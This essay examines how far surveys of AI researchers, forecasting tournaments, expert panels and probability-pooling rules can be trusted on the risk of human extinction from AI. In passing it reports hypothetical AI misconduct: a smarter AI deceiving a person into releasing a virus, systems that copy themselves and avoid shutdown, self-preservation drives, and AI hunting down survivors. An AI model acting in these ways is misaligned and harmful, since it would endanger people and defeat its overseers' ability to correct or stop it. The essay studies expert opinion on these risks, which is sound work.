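Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making a new pathogen to building with Lego without instructions. The parts must come together in the right order and at the right temperature, and one mistake ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests in the same article that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making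 and releasing a virus. The AI would then have someone to do the physical work, but that work would still be as difficult as Xing describes. On the difficulty of making a pathogen, Xing's doubts deserve more weight than the opinion of a machine-learning researcher who has never worked in biology, though they concern only one of the routes to extinction.

A defender of the surveys can reply that no profession is expert in the whole question. If AI researchers have no authority on extinction, neither does anyone who dismisses the risk, and AI researchers at least understand the technology that is supposed to cause it.

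In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He proposed five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson who cannot judge an argument directly can still see whether one side answers the other's objections. Surveys of probabilities give little evidence of this, but respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability once machines do the research. Only 29% thought the argument more than 60% likely to be broadly correct, and 50% put it at 40% or below. Since half the respondents doubted the argument, the survey's median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome is not an endorsement of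 it.

Opinion among leading AI researchers may have shifted since. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of them. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating AI research. But they may have discussed the idea without believing it, and 25 chosen interviewees are not a representative sample of the field.

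Svenska Dagbladet's Nordic poll, which asked about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, found the same kind of split as the AI Impacts surveys. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known for any estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Sharing more information doesn't seem to produce agreement. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk.

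No degree certifies anyone as an expert on extinction. A paper at NeurIPS shows that its author is good at machine learning, but not that they can judge the risk of extinction. The closest thing to a relevant qualification is probably knowledge of AI safety research, and many AI researchers have little of it.

### Field's survey of what researchers know

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to measure that knowledge and explain the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers were from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work.

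Participants rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from interviews with AI researchers. Their answers clustered into two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

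These are tendencies rather than two separate groups of people. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A link can therefore be weak, and many respondents must hold a mixture of beliefs. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

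Field also asked how well participants knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

| Concept | Field | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | Safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: agents with different goals seek the same means, such as survival | Safety | 63% |
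| Coherent extrapolated volition: AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | Safety | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 43% |

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although the argument for extinction risk depends heavily on it. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, which doesn't match his results.) But more than 40% had either never heard of two standard ideas in their own discipline or had only heard of them, so the low familiarity is partly due to how specialised the terms are. How much researchers say they know also depends on how the topic is defined. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found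 that machine-learning researchers were on average moderately familiar with AI safety, under a definition broad enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy.

Participants who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to be less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

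Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, people who learn why a capable system might resist being switched off stop assuming that the off switch will work, and the opinions of the better informed should count for more. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about AI safety and to apply for a fellowship in it. If concern leads to familiarity, the two would be correlated even if the literature were worthless.

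Recruitment may also account for part of the correlation. Field's averages for the safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They were much less likely than the other respondents to call the risks overstated, and they knew the safety concepts better. In a sample this small, seven such people could produce much of a correlation as weak as −0.23. Field also warns that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

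In his survey, Field also tested more directly whether learning the arguments causes concern. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, of which three were warnings about advanced technology and one was an unrelated news article about AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics are unconcerned only because they haven't heard the arguments. However, only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and people learn little about a field from five minutes with an excerpt.

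The most concerned participants in the survey were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so sceptics, too, can accuse the other side of not knowing enough.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

The last of Goldman's tests that bears on knowledge is a track record, and nobody can have one for predicting human extinction. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction, and humanity's survival until 2036 would not refute someone who gave extinction a 10% chance. Researchers' record on AI progress is a separate matter, but Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its predictions against.

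We can at least check whether the answers are consistent. Portfolio.hu reports that researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave an even chance that machines will outdo people at every task by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation will be automatable by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be about the same, but they are 56 years apart.

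In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task was 2047, while the date for every occupation was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of this gap to the time needed for deployment, but respondents were asked when machines could take over every occupation, not when employers would let them. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. The 2016 survey also had a gap, with dates about 45 and 100 years away.

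This strengthens the suspicion that many respondents have no settled forecast. The phrase "every occupation" may make them think of surgeons and judges in a way that "every task" does not. If rewording a question shifts their forecasts about their own technology by half a century, there is little reason to expect their forecasts about extinction, which is further from their work, to be more stable.

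Grace argues that scattered individual predictions do not show that the group's combined judgement is bad. That is true, but 2042 and 2098 are both combined judgements, and they are still inconsistent. A better defence is that both dates moved earlier between the last two waves, by 5 and 18 years respectively, which can show that researchers have become more impressed by AI even if the dates themselves are unreliable.

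The inconsistency most weakens claims that set a deadline. Anyone who takes the 2042 date seriously has to allow some chance of very powerful AI within ten years, but a reader who relies on 2098 instead can consider Hubinger's ten-year timeline far too short.

### What laboratory staff stand to gain

Critics point to laboratory staff's commercial motives for exaggerating the danger, but staff also have motives for playing it down. Many own shares, and their employers need customers, investors and regulators to feel safe. The Los Angeles Times reported that Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of downplaying the power of what they are building.

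Public calls for restraint do not show which motive is stronger, because a company would ask for rules that bind everyone whether it was frightened of its own technology or expected the rules to hurt its competitors more. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on the whole field, because no company can safely slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes.

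Sincere staff may still be unrepresentative. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs making it safe, and those who find the fear silly have less reason to post about it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists estimates much higher than Hubinger's from two people who chose to speak. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. AI Impacts' surveys do little to correct for this, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues from which the surveys draw their sample. AI Impacts thinks those companies' staff are probably under-represented.

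Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun, who considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown, used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, and anyone who has spent a career building AI has a personal reason not to believe that it will kill people. Safety researchers depend on others believing that it might. These pressures probably affect public statements more than survey answers, since one reply among 1,580 will not change a company's valuation. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to say that others overstate catastrophic risks. One would expect the opposite if industry were exaggerating the risks to sell products, but the industry group was tiny.

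Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independent forecasters would have less to gain from a high or low estimate, but they would know less about unreleased models than insiders do unless AI companies gave them access.

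## What forecasting tournaments and structured panels found

Respondents to an AI Impacts survey answer once, in private, and never have to defend their answers. In forecasting tournaments and panels, depending on the design, participants exchange reasons, answer the same question again after hearing objections, and are scored once the outcome is known. If people disagreed about extinction mainly because they answered in haste or had not heard the other side, these methods should reduce the disagreement.

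Scoring gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they really assign to the event.

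The scoring rule is almost useless for forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.38% scores about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, a difference too small to matter in a tournament. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome.

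### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock then helped run a tournament that rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Their organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, held it from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

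Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, and later exchanged views with the other group. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so participants also predicted what others would forecast, and the organisers could score those predictions immediately.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The median probabilities that AI would cause this were as follows.

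| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts | AI experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The AI experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of 200 over the near future but only 8 over the century, so part of their disagreement is about timing. Even for 2100, the tournament's estimate depends heavily on which group is quoted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, says that forecasters in the tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the median for the AI experts alone.

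The superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, but less likely to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their median forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 as 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. By their median forecasts, roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests this is because some people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

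Doubts about whether very capable AI will arrive explain some of the gap between the groups. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, to above 1.5%. This is still about half the estimate the AI experts gave without that assumption.

Neither median represents a settled view within its group. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Only about 30 AI experts answered the question, and the experts as a whole were not typical of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. However, the AI experts' 3% probably isn't just a product of who joined the tournament, because it is not far from the 5% that thousands of researchers gave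 AI Impacts for a broader outcome with no time limit.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

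Overestimating other people's forecasts shows poor judgement, at least about other people. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should give a low estimate for 2030 and a high one for 2100, whether or not they worry about embarrassment.

Some participants offered more ordinary explanations. The superforecasters and experts had worked for months before the two groups could talk to each other, and by then many had lost energy. They argued in written comment threads, which one participant doubted were adequate for such a complicated subject. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These problems make the tournament a weak test of whether good arguments can change minds, and a longer discussion among fewer people would be a better one.

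### From 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million

The organisers also surveyed the public and found the large framing effect that casts doubt on surveys of AI researchers. They first asked college graduates for percentages, and the median answer was a 2% chance, or 1 in 50, that AI would cause extinction by 2100, close to the AI experts' answer.

In the follow-up, graduates saw the examples of unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

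The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so it is unclear which lowered the answers. People who rarely use percentages below 1% may have had no easy way to express "very unlikely" until they saw the examples. Or the examples may have pulled their answers down, just as the percentage scale may have pulled them up earlier. Either way, the public's 2% estimate is unreliable.

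The tournament's forecasters also answered in percentages, and the follow-up did not test them. But both groups gave medians far below 1% for 2030, so they were willing to write very small numbers when they thought them right. This makes an error by a factor of 600,000 unlikely. A smaller error would still matter, since the two groups' forecasts for 2100 differ by only a factor of 8.

### "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk"

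In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. It published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

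Participants debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or an economy less than 1% of its present size, for at least a million years. Matthews (2024), writing in Vox, calls such a collapse "hell on earth". An AI takeover that left billions of people living comfortably would not count, although many surveys would call it disempowerment.

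The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Moving from the sceptics' final estimate to the concerned group's would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

Ignorance or laziness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute therefore asked both sides to find cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration.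 The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding.

Even so, participants' own forecasts implied that one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. A sceptic who tripled an estimate of 0.12% after an alarming test would still be at only 0.36%. The institute points out that this is to be expected, since people who thought one near-term event would settle the matter would already disagree less. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies and for AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term effects on the economy.

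The groups were much closer on the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

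The sceptics took the risk seriously enough to put a 30% chance on a disaster of this kind. Their 0.12% estimate depends heavily on their belief that the world changes slowly, and on their doubts that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone. The concerned group started instead from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

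Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One argued that the concerned side has to rely on long arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can simply point out that no technology has ever killed everyone. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He wrote that if such an argument fails to persuade people with a good record of prediction, it is probably not good enough to be an exception.

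That would be a strong objection if the superforecasters had a good record on AI.

### How the forecasts on AI turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the Persuasion Tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These questions provide some of the resolved forecasts that Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

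| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' column by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. This calculation assumes that the four results are independent. They are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the real ratio must be much lower.

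The experts may also have been closer than the superforecasters on AI because they tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, not because they had special insight into AI. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

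Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

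The institute compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Knowing which forecasters were most accurate therefore does little to show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk.

Thirty-eight questions are too few to reveal much about skill, especially when many were about rare events that did not occur. Small probabilities are also very hard to test. Checking whether events that a forecaster puts at 0.38% really happen that often would take hundreds or thousands of similar forecasts, and even in 1,000 of them, only about four of the events should occur if the forecaster is right.

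Predicting a test score is also a different task from predicting extinction. The trend in test scores is public and covers a few years. A forecast of extinction also depends on what goals AI systems will have, whether they could kill everyone and how governments will respond, over nearly eight decades. The superforecasters' mistakes show that they underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is one part of the problem. They estimated that very capable AI by 2070 would make extinction more than four times as likely, so this mistake is a reason to raise their 0.38% forecast, but not all the way to the concerned group's 20%.

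### A panel that answers every month

In summer 2025 the institute began surveying some of the same kinds of people about AI every month. The project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), follows computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the general public. The panel repeats some questions, which lets researchers see whether individuals change their minds.

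The panel's experts have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader objected that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and four earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than it looked. The score still exceeded the experts' forecast for 2026 and matched their forecast for 2030.

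Forecasters also seem to change their minds when they see progress, which they rarely did when they only heard arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers people gave in summer 2025 with those the same people gave nine months later. Respondents rated the effect AI will have had on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. Both groups now give an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters expect it in 2047 and the experts in 2050.

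The superforecasters of 2022 were much more doubtful, giving a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The definitions and participants differ, but the 0.38% figure comes from people who expected much slower progress than superforecasters do now.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

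| By | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is the probability, assuming extremely fast progress, of a disaster that could leave 90% of people alive. Headlines will probably misreport it as a risk of extinction. A reader who gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75% would get an overall risk of such a disaster of 4% by 2100 (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%), and the probability of extinction would have to be lower than that.

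The scenario names can also mislead. The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) argues that the slow scenario in one of the panel's earlier surveys already described something close to AGI by 2030. If the 2026 survey used a similar description, its 2% figure does not apply to a world in which AI progress stalls. The earlier survey also asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for events, which differs from asking how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on this point after readers complained, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

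The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. Their low 2022 estimates of extinction risk may therefore have had more to do with how hard it is to kill everyone than with a belief that AI is safe.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In the Delphi method, experts exchange reasons as they do in forecasting tournaments, but they don't compete. They answer anonymously and explain their ratings, then read what the others wrote and may revise their own ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for famous or senior people to sway the rest. Repeating the process also removes disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently.

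In late 2025, Alexander Saeri and his colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds, publishing the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm for each of 24 risks, ranging from false information to AI-enabled weapons. Assuming that organisations and governments continue as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. With practical safety measures, all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

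"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question used a death toll about 800 times as high, and a financial loss need not kill anyone. An expert could therefore give a 20% chance to a cyberattack costing more than $100 billion and almost none to extinction, without contradiction.

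The percentages look high even for harm of that size. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the implied probability is lower, but the Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5%. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave at most a one-in-four chance, by 2031, of an event for which the threshold was only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion of damage. The Delphi study also counted intangible harm and reported means rather than medians, so the two results may be closer than they seem.

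Saeri and his colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings of a question, but the Delphi panel had no resolved forecasts to check whether its members' probabilities were too high.

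## How separate probabilities are combined into one

A survey of AI researchers produces hundreds or thousands of probabilities, but a headline usually reports only one. Pooling uses a rule to combine several people's probabilities into a single figure. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed many such rules, which Genest and Zidek (1986) classify in *Combining Probability Distributions*. The choice of rule matters a great deal for extinction risk, because the estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

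### Four estimates, three answers

Suppose four researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Three common rules give three different results.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1% + 1% + 10% + 50%) ÷ 4 | 15.3% |
| Median | halfway between the middle answers, 1% and 10% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | fourth root of (1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9 × 1/1), which gives odds of 0.0326 | 3.2% |

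Linear pooling combines probabilities into a weighted average, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the p's are the individual probabilities and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The simplest case is the arithmetic mean, in which all the weights are equal.

The geometric mean of odds is a case of logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling. It is the nth root of the product of the n odds, (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). The combined probability is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds, here 0.0326 ÷ 1.0326.

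The highest result is nearly five times the lowest, although the researchers' opinions are the same in each row. The rules differ mainly in how much extreme answers affect the result. If the least worried researcher lowers their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 0.6%. If the most worried researcher raises their estimate from 50% to 90%, the arithmetic mean rises to 25.3% and the geometric mean of odds to 5.3%. The median stays at 5.5% in both cases.

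An answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other answers are. A few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave that answer for human extinction by 2100, according to a comment on *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*. An analyst could replace each zero with a small number, but the result would then depend on whether that number was 0.1% or one in a million.

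*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the same problem in AI Impacts' 2023 data on when machines will be able to do all human work. For nearly every year, many respondents' fitted forecasts were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds calculated after raising every forecast below 10% to 10% and lowering every forecast above 90% to 90%. Taking the arithmetic mean therefore treats a researcher who says 1% much like one who says 10%. That may be wise if the people who give very low figures are overconfident, but otherwise it discards a real disagreement.

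### What each rule preserves and loses

One way to choose a rule is to list the properties it should have and see which rules have them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains the best-known result of this kind. Suppose that when all members of a group hold the same opinions, the group should hold them too, and that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the probabilities its members give that event. If there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only kind of rule that meets both conditions.

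The second condition protects against manipulation. A survey organiser who uses linear pooling cannot change the pooled risk of extinction by adding other outcomes to the list or merging some of them, as long as respondents' estimates stay the same.

Geometric pooling lacks this protection. For example, one researcher might give 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment, while another gives 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment. Both give the two outcomes a combined probability of 10%. An analyst who pools the combined outcome also gets 10%. But one who pools extinction, disempowerment and "neither" separately, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, gets 3.1% for each disaster and 6.25% for the pair, which is lower than either researcher's estimate. Since many surveys count extinction and disempowerment together and others separate them, the pooling method could create an apparent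 disagreement between surveys.

Another weakness of linear pooling is that the result depends on whether an analyst averages the opinions before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of extinction at 50% and another at 1%, and a test of an AI system gives a result that is 60% likely if extinction is coming and 20% likely if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. If both researchers update first, they move to 75% and 2.9%, and their mean is 39%. If the analyst averages their original opinions and then updates the average, the result is 51%.

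Geometric pooling gives 23% in either order. This independence from order is called external Bayesianity. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* derived the geometric rule from it under certain technical conditions. Dietrich and List value it because, without it, someone could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release information.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, think the failure does linear pooling little harm, because new evidence also shows whom to trust. In the example, before the test, the worried researcher thought the result 40% likely and the sceptic only about 20%. If they began with equal weights, the worried researcher should now get about two thirds of the weight. Averaging their updated opinions with the new weights gives 51%, the same as averaging first and then updating. This method works only if the analyst knows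 how likely each person thought the evidence was, and surveys of AI researchers do not record this.

Averaging can also make two claims look connected when everyone consulted thinks they are unrelated. Suppose the worried researcher gives a 90% chance to superintelligence arriving this century and a 90% chance to its being misaligned, while the sceptic gives 10% to each. Both think the claims are unrelated, so they put the chance of both being true at 81% and 1% respectively, which averages to 41%. But the average for each claim alone is 50%, and if the claims were unrelated, the chance of both being true would be only 25%. Dietrich and List note that geometric pooling does not always avoid this problem, and they doubt that a rule should preserve independence when that independence is only a coincidence.

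A few extreme answers cannot move the median far, but the medians for different outcomes may not add up to 100%. If one researcher gives 20% to extinction and 0% to disempowerment, another gives the reverse, and a third gives 0% to both, the medians are 0% for extinction, 0% for disempowerment and 80% for "neither", which add up to only 80%.

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of reaching an accurate probability. It gives everyone a say, which suits a newspaper that wants to report what researchers believe. A reader who wants to know the probability of extinction needs some reason to think that the average of the researchers' estimates is close to correct.

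### Lehrer and Wagner's model of consensus

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner thought such a reason could come from the researchers' respect for one another. In the method from their 1981 book on rational consensus, each member of a group divides a total weight of 1 among the members, including themselves, according to how much they trust each person's judgement on the question. Everyone then replaces their own estimate with the weighted average of all the estimates, and repeats this until the estimates agree.

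Suppose the worried researcher, who estimates the risk at 50%, gives her own estimate a weight of 0.6 and the sceptic's 0.4. The sceptic, who estimates it at 1%, gives her estimate a weight of 0.2 and his own 0.8. The weights form a matrix with the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). After one round, her estimate becomes 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 1%, or 30.4%, and his becomes 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or 10.8%.

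| Round | Worried researcher | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| Limit | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Each round reduces the gap between the two estimates to 40% of its previous size. In the limit, the worried researcher's original estimate has a weight of one third and the sceptic's has two thirds, so the consensus is 50% × 1/3 + 1% × 2/3, or about 17%. Larger groups also converge under weak conditions, provided that chains of respect link the members. If safety researchers and sceptics formed two camps that gave each other no weight, they would never agree.

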